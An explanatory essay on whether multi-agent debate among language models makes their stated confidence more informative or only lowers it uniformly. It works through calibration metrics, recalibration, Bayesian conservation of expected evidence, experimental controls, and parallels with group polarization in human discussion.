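# Whether deliberation among language models calibrates their confidence or only lowers it

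## What confidence and deliberation mean for language models

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and it can be used to answer questions. Its confidence is the probability it gives that its answer is correct. In deliberation, several models work on the same question, and each receives the others' answers or reasons before answering again. Both the answers and the confidence often change. The change may make confidence a better guide to which answers are right, or it may only lower or raise confidence for right and wrong answers alike.

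Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A model's confidence can be poorly calibrated and still discriminate, as Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at least 50% likely to settle, put a probability on each, and then try to settle them. Eighty-seven problems survived an audit. The model's mean probability on these was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. The probabilities were far too high but still useful for ranking the problems: a random solved problem had a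 higher probability than a random unsolved one about 71% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This statistic, called AUROC, is a common measure of discrimination.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) prints a typical prompt in full. The model sees the question and its own response and is asked for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). Some researchers use verbal classes instead of a numeric score. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has ten, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

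Confidence can also come from token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as confidence. For longer answers, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer doesn't score lower just because it is longer. A hybrid method called P(True) asks the model whether a proposed answer is true or false and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence.

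Researchers can also measure confidence by agreement. They ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how many answers match. In a group, they can use the share of agents that give the same answer.

These methods often disagree, even about the same model on the same question. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. They elicited stated confidence in three formats: a whole number, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing under a rule that penalized errors. The rank correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, much lower than expected if all three measured the same quantity. Of 15,000 numerical scores, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in more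 than a quarter of those cases the same model chose to pass when allowed to. Agreement among ten samples distinguished right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as the verbal labels did, although its calibration error was larger.

A small study found the opposite. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two model families on 100 trivia questions and measured AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 for stated confidence, against 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three extra samples. Three samples measure agreement only coarsely, which may explain part of the reversal. Repeated errors explain the rest. For four of one model's nine wrong answers, all three extra samples gave the same wrong answer. Agreement measures consistency, so a misconception that recurs in every sample looks like certainty. A group of copies of one model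 has the same weakness.

Token probabilities depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text. The token-probability score had an average AUROC of 0.57 after a bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so either method can score higher depending on the preceding text, which not every earlier paper reports.

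It is also unclear what a model's stated confidence measures. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer and rate their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to pass the answer on to a user or withdraw it. In four non-reasoning models, stated confidence predicted the later decision clearly better than it predicted correctness, while token probabilities predicted the two about equally well. The result for stated confidence also held in four reasoning models. It fits the ownership bias described in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). Six open-weight models gave an answer 16 to 27 points more confidence on average, depending on the method, when the transcript presented it as the model's own than when the same answer came from the user. In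 a discussion among models, peers' answers normally arrive in the user's part of the transcript, so some of this bias could well carry over, though that experiment involved no peers.

### Confidence before anyone has spoken

Models in debate experiments tend to state very high confidence before the debate begins. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) covers debates on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions. Across 24,500 agent-question pairs, about a quarter of the initial answers were wrong, but mean stated confidence was 99.5 on right answers and 97.2 on wrong ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports similar overconfidence in GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave 123 answers a confidence of 90–100, with a mean of 98.5, and got 83% of them right.

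Starting this close to 100% makes the effect of supporting evidence hard to measure. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) points out that a model that already states 100% cannot go higher, so nobody can tell whether the evidence had any effect. In the paper's experiment, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the very ends of the scale in all 15 model configurations.

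Not every current model sits at the ceiling, however. *EarthRecord* (2026) had twelve models answer questions about changes in land cover from decades of satellite data and report a confidence between 0 and 1 each time. Six of them show the spread:

| Model | Mean confidence, right | Mean confidence, wrong | AUROC | Runs at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 89.1% |
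| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 36.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 45.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 4.8% |

Opus 5.5 was, if anything, too cautious. When it stated a confidence below 0.7, it was still right 79% of the time. Calibration depends on the task as well as the model. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to name the author of a text. Opus 5.5 averaged 15% confidence and 17% accuracy, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and 5% accuracy.

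The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is wider in some newer models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models whether face portraits were real. The gap was within about two points of zero for most of the models they tested in June 2026, and between 8.5 and 12.4 points for three models released in July.

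A model's level of confidence can depend more on the model than on the question. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), mean confidence ranged from 62 to 88 across six models, and in three of them higher confidence was associated with wrong answers. A mixed group's confidence before deliberation therefore depends on which models are in it.

### One round of discussion

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard exchange, which became known as multi-agent debate. One of its examples is a word problem about the number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

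Two copies of a model first answer a math problem independently. One sets up the algebra wrongly and answers 225. The other finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answers 595. The program then pastes each reply into the other copy's prompt, with a request to use it as additional information and give an updated response. The second copy stays at 595. The first adopts the correct number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. After another exchange, both answer 595. If agents still disagree at the end, a majority vote can decide the answer. Experiments on confidence also collect a confidence rating with the first and last answers, and often average the final ratings across the group.

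Du and colleagues raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% for three agents debating over two rounds. A majority vote without any exchange reached 69.0%, and a single agent that reviewed its own work reached 72.1%. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 77% for a single agent, 81% for a majority vote and 85% for debate. Studies of confidence need similar comparisons, since a second attempt may change a model's confidence even without peers. Careful designs therefore include a self-reflection control, in which a model answers again without seeing other models' answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) uses one throughout. Du and colleagues also found that their agents were "agreeable", perhaps as a result of training on human feedback, and that prompts which made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

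Researchers use "debate" for quite different arrangements. In a cooperative discussion like the one about the gems, every agent may change its answer at any time, and its confidence refers to its current answer. In an assigned-side debate, the experimenter gives each agent a position to defend, so an agent may be arguing for an answer it would not have picked, and its confidence may refer to its chance of winning. The members of a judging panel take no side. They read a debate between others and assign a probability to the verdict. Some systems mix these forms. In *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), agents argue for assigned answers and then vote freely.

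### What can happen to confidence

Suppose a group begins with a mean confidence of 90 on its right answers and 85 on its wrong ones. These invented figures show where discussion might take it:

| Outcome | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence becomes more informative | 92 | 60 |
| It falls uniformly (deflation) | 75 | 70 |
| It rises uniformly (inflation) | 97 | 92 |
| It follows the majority | 97 with most peers, 70 against them | 97 with most peers, 70 against them |
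| It stays tied to the first answer | 90 | 85 |

Deflation is the easiest of these to mistake for progress. The MMLU-Pro agents had an average confidence of 99.5 on right answers and 97.2 on wrong ones. Subtracting 24 points from every score would bring their average confidence down to their accuracy of about 75%, and measured calibration would improve greatly. But the confidence gap between right and wrong answers would still be 2.3 points, so the scores would be no better for picking out errors.

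Following the majority is harder to judge, because majorities are often right. When they are, confidence that rises with agreement will also better separate right answers from wrong ones. This fails when the group converges on an error, and *From Debate to Decision* (2026) warns that social reinforcement may lead debating agents to agree unanimously on a wrong answer. Work on single models gives some support to the last row of the table. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence depends on the answer it has committed to and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is true. An agent that keeps its answer through a discussion may therefore change its stated confidence little.

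### What depends on the number

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a system acting on its own needs a signal for when to defer, re-plan, ask or stop. Confidence is the obvious candidate. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and an abstention earns nothing. With confidence *c*, answering has an expected value of *c* − λ(1 − *c*), which is at least zero when *c* ≥ λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 4 puts the threshold at 80%. At that threshold, the MMLU-Pro agents would answer nearly everything before the 24-point cut in their confidence and almost nothing after it, so in neither case would the threshold separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

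Models do not apply this rule well by themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) announced penalties of up to 100 points, and the models still answered almost every question. Scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold for the models, using their stated confidence. At high penalties on a very hard exam, GPT-5-nano's normalised score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, about what it would have earned by never answering.

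People deciding where to spend their time need only the ranking. In the conjecture experiment, the 17 problems with a stated chance of 75% or more contained four of the nine solutions, while the other 70 contained five. A mathematician could have used that list to choose problems even though its percentages were wrong, and a uniform fall in confidence would not have changed the ranking.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) starts from a mathematical model in which agents give one another's answers equal weight, and the expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round. Weighting the answers by confidence makes that belief rise, provided that confidence correlates positively with being right. But the result of a weighted vote can depend on how high the confidence levels are, as well as on their order. If two agents back one answer at 60% each and a third backs another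 at 95%, the pair wins by 1.20 to 0.95. If all three then drop by 30 points, the lone agent wins by 0.65 to 0.60, although no agent has learned anything new about the question.

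## How to score a change in confidence

Suppose a group answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and states 90% confidence every time. After a discussion, its numbers change. Researchers mostly use four metrics to judge whether the new numbers are better, and these can give conflicting results for the same discussion.

### The four metrics

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy among answers of similar confidence. The researcher sorts the *N* answers into bins, usually ten or fifteen of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between mean confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers *n*:

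ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

All 100 answers in the example fall into one bin, so ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

The Brier score is the mean of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence in an answer and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can be calculated without grouping answers into bins. If every answer is given at 90% confidence and 60% are right, each right answer contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.33.

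Log loss is the mean of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the stated confidence *c* for a right answer and 1 − *c* for a wrong one. The loss for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%. Stated confidence in debate experiments is often 100%, so researchers who use log loss have to cap the scores, and the result then depends on the cap.

The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it believes. Expected calibration error (ECE) lacks this property. As Lin and colleagues point out, a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

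AUROC depends only on the order of the answers by confidence, and a tie between a right answer and a wrong one counts as half. The example has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, all of them ties, so AUROC is 0.5.

The table sets this record beside four others. Its reliability, resolution and uncertainty columns are the parts of the Brier score, explained below.

| Record of 100 answers | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | Log loss | AUROC |
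|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right, all at 90% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 60 right, all at 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 50 at 80% (40 right), 50 at 40% (20 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 50 at 100% (40 right), 50 at 60% (20 right) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | ∞ | 0.71 |
| 75 right, all at 90% | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

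The second row shows uniform deflation. ECE drops to zero and the Brier score improves by more than a quarter, but AUROC stays at 0.5. The third row shows what a useful discussion might produce. Its Brier score is 0.13 better than the first row's, but uniform deflation alone would account for 0.09 of that improvement.

The fourth row has the same order as the third, but every score is 20 points higher. Its ECE is much worse than that of stating 60% every time, and its Brier score is no better. But its scores still separate likely successes from likely failures, and subtracting 20 points from each would correct the calibration.

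In the last row, the discussion raises accuracy to 75% but leaves every confidence score at 90%, so ECE halves without any change in confidence. The Brier score comes close to that of the sorted record, even though the confidence scores do not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the decomposition in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

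Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaged over the bins with the same weights as in ECE. Despite the name, a high value means poor calibration. Resolution is the squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, averaged in the same way. It is zero when every bin is equally accurate. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times one minus the overall accuracy. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, a 2026 paper, extends the split to a family of scoring rules.

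In weather forecasting, the uncertainty term of the Brier score is the same for every forecaster, since they all predict the same days. When a model gives its confidence in its own answer, the event it predicts is that the answer is right. A discussion that changes accuracy therefore also changes the uncertainty term and, with it, the Brier score, as in the last row of the table.

The parts of the Brier score can favor a different method than ECE does. In the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, agreement among samples had a worse ECE than stated confidence, but its higher resolution gave it the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). After recalibration, stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never went above 50%.

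Deliberation can change one part of the Brier score and leave another unchanged. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. Averaging independent agents and letting agents criticize one another gave the same reliability, 0.020. Resolution was 0.110 for the independent agents and 0.100 for the debaters, so the debaters' Brier score was slightly worse. With only 100 questions, a difference this small could easily be chance, but the example shows how splitting the score can identify which part got worse.

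Resolution can mislead because it does not depend on direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who states 0% for everything true and 100% for everything false, and so has the highest possible resolution. Reliability is then 1 and AUROC is 0, so checking all three measures reveals the reversal. The Brier decomposition is also only approximate when scores vary within a bin. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the combined parts differed from the Brier score of stated confidence by 0.003 to 0.006, which is about as large as some of the effects that deliberation studies look for.

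### What rescaling can and cannot change

A strictly increasing rescaling preserves the order of the scores, so it leaves AUROC unchanged, though it may greatly improve ECE and the Brier score. Two common methods are temperature scaling and Platt scaling. The first divides the log-odds of each score, ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)), by a constant. The second multiplies the log-odds, or sometimes the raw score, by a slope and adds a constant before converting the result back to a probability. In both, the researcher chooses the constants using questions with known answers.

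Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, applied Platt scaling to panels of agents, using the share of votes for the winning answer as the confidence. Across five benchmarks, the mean ECE fell from 0.180 to 0.082, while AUROC stayed at 0.728. Platt scaling leaves AUROC unchanged when the fitted slope is positive, as it normally is. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found a positive slope in all 22 of its pairings of model and task.

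With enough labeled questions, a low ECE is easy to achieve. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) compared ways of measuring confidence in models that describe the internal activity of other models. Recalibration brought nearly every method to a low ECE, even methods whose raw confidence was higher on wrong answers than on right ones. AUROC still distinguished the methods.

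*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Platt scaling squeezed all of a Llama model's scores into the range from 56% to 61%. The resulting ECE was 0.021, and the AUROC was 0.481, slightly worse than chance. A strictly increasing map preserves the order of the scores, so it can't change AUROC. The small loss of AUROC, which the paper treats as inherent to recalibration, must therefore have another source, perhaps a negative slope or rounding that created ties.

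Models can also rank hypotheses well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models the results of biological experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Platt scaling corrected much of the miscalibration. Telling the models to start from a prior of 50% modestly improved calibration but worsened discrimination, so an instruction that shifts overall confidence can also disrupt the ranking.

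ECE can even fall because fewer bins are in use. Lin and colleagues note that its value depends on the number and type of bins, enough to change which method ranks first, and that small samples bias it. If ten answers each have a 50% chance of being right and are all stated at 50% confidence, calibration is perfect, but the share of right answers will differ from 50% by 12 percentage points on average. With 100 answers in the bin, the average difference is 4 points. If a discussion gathers widely scattered scores into one bin, some of the fall in ECE comes from this reduction in noise.

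### When the answer changes

An agent gives option A a 55% chance and option B 45%. After hearing a peer, it gives A 30% and B 70%, and answers B. Its confidence in "my answer" has risen by 15 points, while its probability for A has fallen by 25. "My answer" meant A before the exchange and B after it, so the 15-point rise doesn't measure a change in confidence in either option.

*CRAwDAD* (2025) has pairs of models debate questions about cause and effect. A model that adopted its opponent's answer often became more confident in it than it had been in its own, and a model that defended its answer did not lose confidence. The average change in confidence across both groups would be a poor measure of either.

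When agents switch answers, they also change which answers count as right and wrong. Suppose 60 right answers are stated at 90% and 40 wrong ones at 70%. After discussion, 20 of the mistaken agents adopt the right answer but still state 70%. Mean confidence on right answers drops from 90% to 85%, which looks like deflation even though no agent changed its stated confidence. Switching can also mislead AUROC. Suppose that, in the third row of the table, discussion corrects 20 of the 30 errors stated at 40% and changes nothing else. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.50 because most of the errors that were easy to spot are gone.

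The cleanest remedy is to ask for probabilities over the same fixed options before and after deliberation, and to score the probability given to the correct option. Yes-or-no claims make this easy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges rate fixed claims before and after a debate, and the main measure of confidence is how far their ratings move toward the truth on average.

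Open-ended questions have no list of options to rate, so researchers can ask each agent to rate its original answer again along with its new one, or at least report results separately for agents that switched answers and agents that kept them. Switches are often rare. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), members of two-member groups changed their option in only 4 to 5% of turns. At that rate, a single round with three agents and 200 questions would produce 24 to 30 switches, which researchers would then have to divide into moves toward the right answer and moves away from it. Because agents aren't assigned to switch, those that do may have been less sure to begin with, so comparing them with agents that kept their answers doesn't isolate the effect of switching.

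### Why confidence should not be expected to fall

Suppose an agent is 80% confident in its answer, and a peer would agree 85% of the time if the answer were right and 30% of the time if it were wrong. The chance of agreement is then 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.74, and by Bayes' rule agreement should raise the agent's confidence to 0.68/0.74, or 92%. The chance of disagreement is 0.26, and disagreement should lower the agent's confidence to 46%. The average of 92% and 46%, weighted by how likely each is, is 80%, the agent's original confidence.

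The same holds for any claim *H* and any possible evidence *E*, since

P(*H*) = P(*H*|*E*) P(*E*) + P(*H*|not *E*) P(not *E*)

The right side is the expected probability after learning whether *E* is true. An agent that expects to be 70% confident after the discussion should already be 70% confident. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* takes its title from this law, and probability theorists call such a sequence of beliefs a martingale.

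A predictable fall in confidence therefore indicates an error. If a group's mean probability for fixed claims drops from 90% to 70% in one discussion after another, the two averages can't both match the share of claims that are true, because that share hasn't changed. The starting average is usually more likely to be wrong. If the answer key confirms that it was too high, the discussion has corrected an existing error, but subtracting 20 points beforehand would have worked as well. Without the key, the fall alone can't show which average was wrong, because agents can also start at an accurate 70% and fall to an inaccurate 50%.

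The law is compatible with the ordinary experience that evidence tends to push people toward the truth. *What's BLUF?*, a post from the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the objection that someone who gives an event a 60% chance will, on average, revise toward 100% as information arrives. This is true if the event is going to happen, but the forecaster doesn't know that it is.

The example of the agent and its peer shows how both can be true. The agent's expected confidence after hearing the peer is 85% if its answer is right and 60% if it is wrong. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these again average to 80%. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives a symmetrical example in which two rival hypotheses start at 50% each, and expected confidence rises to 60% in the true one and falls to 40% in the false one. New information creates a difference between confidence in right claims and confidence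 in wrong ones. A shift in average confidence across all claims comes from correcting or creating an error in the general level.

Some tests of this law don't require knowing the correct answers. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*) and movement as the squared change in *p*. For a rational agent, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. A fall from 90% to 70% is a movement of 0.04, but it raises uncertainty from 0.09 to 0.21. One such fall doesn't prove that the updating is irrational, since evidence sometimes goes against a sound belief, but a long run of them does. Over three thousand human forecasters, rating nearly 300 geopolitical events, moved 20% more on average than their reduction in uncertainty justified, so excess movement isn't unique to machines. The test detects drift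 toward 50% but can't detect errors in updates that begin at 50%.

Another test cannot detect a uniform drop in confidence. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) regresses the change in belief on the starting belief and uses the slope as the score. A positive slope means that models move further in the direction they already leaned. If every belief falls by 20 points, the slope is zero, because the fall appears only in the intercept, which is not part of the score. The paper reports positive slopes in 51 of 54 set-ups where a model reasoned alone, and no significant slope in any of 18 set-ups where two copies of a model debated forecasting questions. The debate result therefore doesn't show whether the debates lowered confidence uniformly.

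An update can also go in the right direction but be too large. Igoe and colleagues measured this by comparing each change in a model's log-odds with the change in the actual odds that the hypothesis was true. A slope of 1 means the changes are the right size. An untrained Qwen3 model answering without a reasoning step had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The frontier models also overreacted. The models' evidence came from experiments rather than peers, but the same calculation would work on a transcript of a discussion.

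### A test for deliberation experiments

A reasonable starting point is to measure how each agent's probability for its first answer changes during deliberation, even if the agent later switches to another answer. The score is the average change for right first answers minus the average change for wrong ones. If the probability falls by an average of 15 points in both groups, the score is zero. If it rises by 2 points for right answers and falls by 25 for wrong ones, the score is 27.

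Most claims of improvement require a positive difference between the change in confidence on right answers and the change on wrong ones, but rescaling alone can produce one. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports an optimal temperature of 3.3 for the model Gemma 3 12B on a two-choice task. That temperature turns 99% confidence into 80% and 90% into 66%. If right answers began at 99% and wrong ones at 90%, they would fall by 19 and 24 points, and the gap between them would widen from 9 points to 14. The rescaling adds no information and leaves AUROC unchanged.

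So the researcher should compare the post-discussion scores with recalibrated pre-discussion scores rather than raw ones. To recalibrate, the researcher uses some questions to fit an increasing map from pre-discussion confidence to the chance of being right, then applies the map to the remaining questions. The questions must be separate because a map looks better than it is on the questions used to fit it. If the post-discussion scores are no better than the recalibrated ones, the discussion has achieved nothing that adjusting the original scores with a few constants could not. It is fairer to fit a map for the post-discussion scores too, because otherwise a record like the fourth row of the table will score worse because of an error that subtraction could fix. On fixed claims, the remaining difference in Brier score is then mostly a difference in resolution.

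One objection to comparing discussion with recalibration is that only recalibration uses an answer key. Igoe and colleagues raise this about their own comparison, and it has some force, because where no key exists, even lowering confidence uniformly may be useful. But the key can sometimes come from another subject. When they trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, calibration carried over and ranking ability did not, although calibration may have carried over because half the hypotheses in every area were true. A deliberation study could likewise fit its recalibration map on one subject and test it on another. Discussion would beat this fixed map if it lowered confidence more in the subjects where agents make more errors.

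The self-reflection control matters most when confidence starts near 100%. A model at 99% has almost no room to rise, so any variation in its second reply tends to lower the average, with or without peers. Answers can also change without peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* classifies 1,923 agent-question pairs as reconsideration and 960 as strict conformity, in which the agent kept its answer under self-reflection and then adopted a peer's when shown only that answer. Without the control, an experimenter could easily have attributed both kinds of change to the peers. The control should use the same number of rounds as the discussion and the same wording when asking for confidence.

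A plain average of independent answers is also needed as a baseline, because averaging several agents' scores cancels some of their noise and breaks ties, so a group's AUROC can exceed a single agent's without any discussion. The number of agents who agree also helps indicate whether an answer is correct, but discussion can make it less reliable. Huang and colleagues ran the same agents on the same questions with and without communication. Among independent agents, the vote share understated accuracy on grade-school mathematics. When agents passed their answers along a chain, it overstated accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

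The independent group should also have the same information as the debating group and, ideally, use the same number of tokens. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gave every arrangement the same model, tools and prompt template, since otherwise a gain might come from extra information. But they let token use vary. Three debating agents used about 36,000 tokens per question and three independent agents about 15,400, so the debate used roughly as many tokens as seven independent agents would have.

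Ratings from agents in the same group are not independent. If *m* ratings of a question have a correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ratings. With three agents and a correlation of 0.8, 300 ratings of 100 questions carry about as much information as 115 independent ratings. Discussion tends to raise the correlation, so the same number of ratings tends to carry less information after discussion than before.

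The usual solution is to resample whole questions, keeping each question's ratings together, and to compare conditions on the questions they share. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does this with 10,000 resamples of the paired difference in Brier score. It leaves out any question that either model failed to answer, because such failures are not random. Pairing removes the variation due to differences in difficulty between questions, but detecting small effects still takes many questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming a gap as small as the one they found between independent agents and debaters would take roughly 2,000 to 2,500 questions after correction for multiple comparisons.

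## What discussion does to confidence in human groups

Psychologists have compared people's judgments before and after discussion since the 1960s. Their best-known finding is group polarization, in which a group's opinions usually move further in the direction they already leaned. Sunstein (2009), in *Going to Extremes*, treats this as the normal result of deliberation, contrary to the intuition that people who talk will meet in the middle. Fewer experiments have measured confidence. In the laboratory, discussion has mostly raised it, whether or not the answers improved.

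### Group polarization

In Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni's classic 1969 experiment, French students rated their agreement with statements about Charles de Gaulle or about Americans from −3 to +3. Small groups then discussed each statement until they agreed on a rating, and afterwards each member rated it again alone. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a review of ten such studies by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives the averages. The mean attitude to de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and that to Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. The shift persisted in the private ratings, so members hadn't just given way for the sake of agreement.

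In later experiments, people who answered twice without a discussion showed no such shift. That comparison serves the same purpose as the self-reflection control in studies of language models. The shift doesn't require pressure to agree either. In 1970, Myers and Bishop let members keep their own ratings, and groups of relatively prejudiced people still went from −1.10 to −3.01 on a 19-point scale of racial attitudes. Less prejudiced groups went from 2.94 to 3.41. However, arguing for a view is different from rating it twice. Brauer (1995) found that attitudes became more extreme as people expressed them repeatedly, which any discussion lets them do.

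Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and from conservative Colorado Springs met in separate groups. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Views within each group also became more similar. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of truth would therefore have trusted both cities' groups more, even though their conclusions were now further apart.

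Discussion can also make people's views less extreme. Colorado Politics (2026) describes deliberations organized by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which participants went through evidence on contested issues. Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. They had heard evidence about taxes and crime that countered their concerns, and like-minded people are less likely to bring up such evidence.

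A group's average can become more extreme even if no member does. Lamm and colleagues attribute much of the published effect to minorities that move toward the majority, though they don't think this is the only cause. Whether such a move raises or lowers confidence depends on the measure. Suppose four people give a claim probabilities of 90%, 70%, 60% and 30%, and the doubter moves to 50% after a discussion. The group's mean probability for the claim rises from 62.5% to 67.5%. But the members' average confidence in whichever answer they favored falls from 72.5% to 67.5%, because the doubter had been 70% sure that the claim was false and is now undecided.

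A more extreme judgment isn't necessarily an error, either. If four people start from even odds, draw on independent information and each arrive at 70%, Bayes' rule puts the combined probability at almost 97%. If all four rely on the same news story, it stays at 70%. Attitudes to de Gaulle can't be marked right or wrong, so these experiments can't show whether the groups were justified in becoming more extreme. A 1971 analysis by Willem Doise is more relevant to confidence, because its participants estimated likelihoods from 0 to 100%. On that scale a more extreme opinion is also a more confident one, and discussion made the groups' estimates more extreme.

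### Arguments and comparison

Psychologists have offered two main explanations of polarization. According to persuasive-arguments theory, a group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side, and some of them are new to some members. According to social-comparison theory, people want to hold the favored attitude at least as strongly as those around them, so they shift once they learn what the others think.

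Social comparison theory and persuasive-arguments theory predict different results when a group is made up of two opposed camps. The gap between the camps should widen if people compare themselves with their own camp, and narrow if they hear new arguments from the other. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments of this kind with 455 undergraduates, in which the gap narrowed greatly. The usual polarization also appeared but was much smaller. The camps converged less on popular topics, which fits persuasive-arguments theory, since people have probably already heard most of the arguments about them.

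Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that social comparison motivates the shifts in attitude that follow group discussion, and that arguments only facilitate them. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments alone are enough to produce the shifts. Daniel Isenberg concluded in a 1986 meta-analysis that both processes contribute and that arguments tend to have the larger effect.

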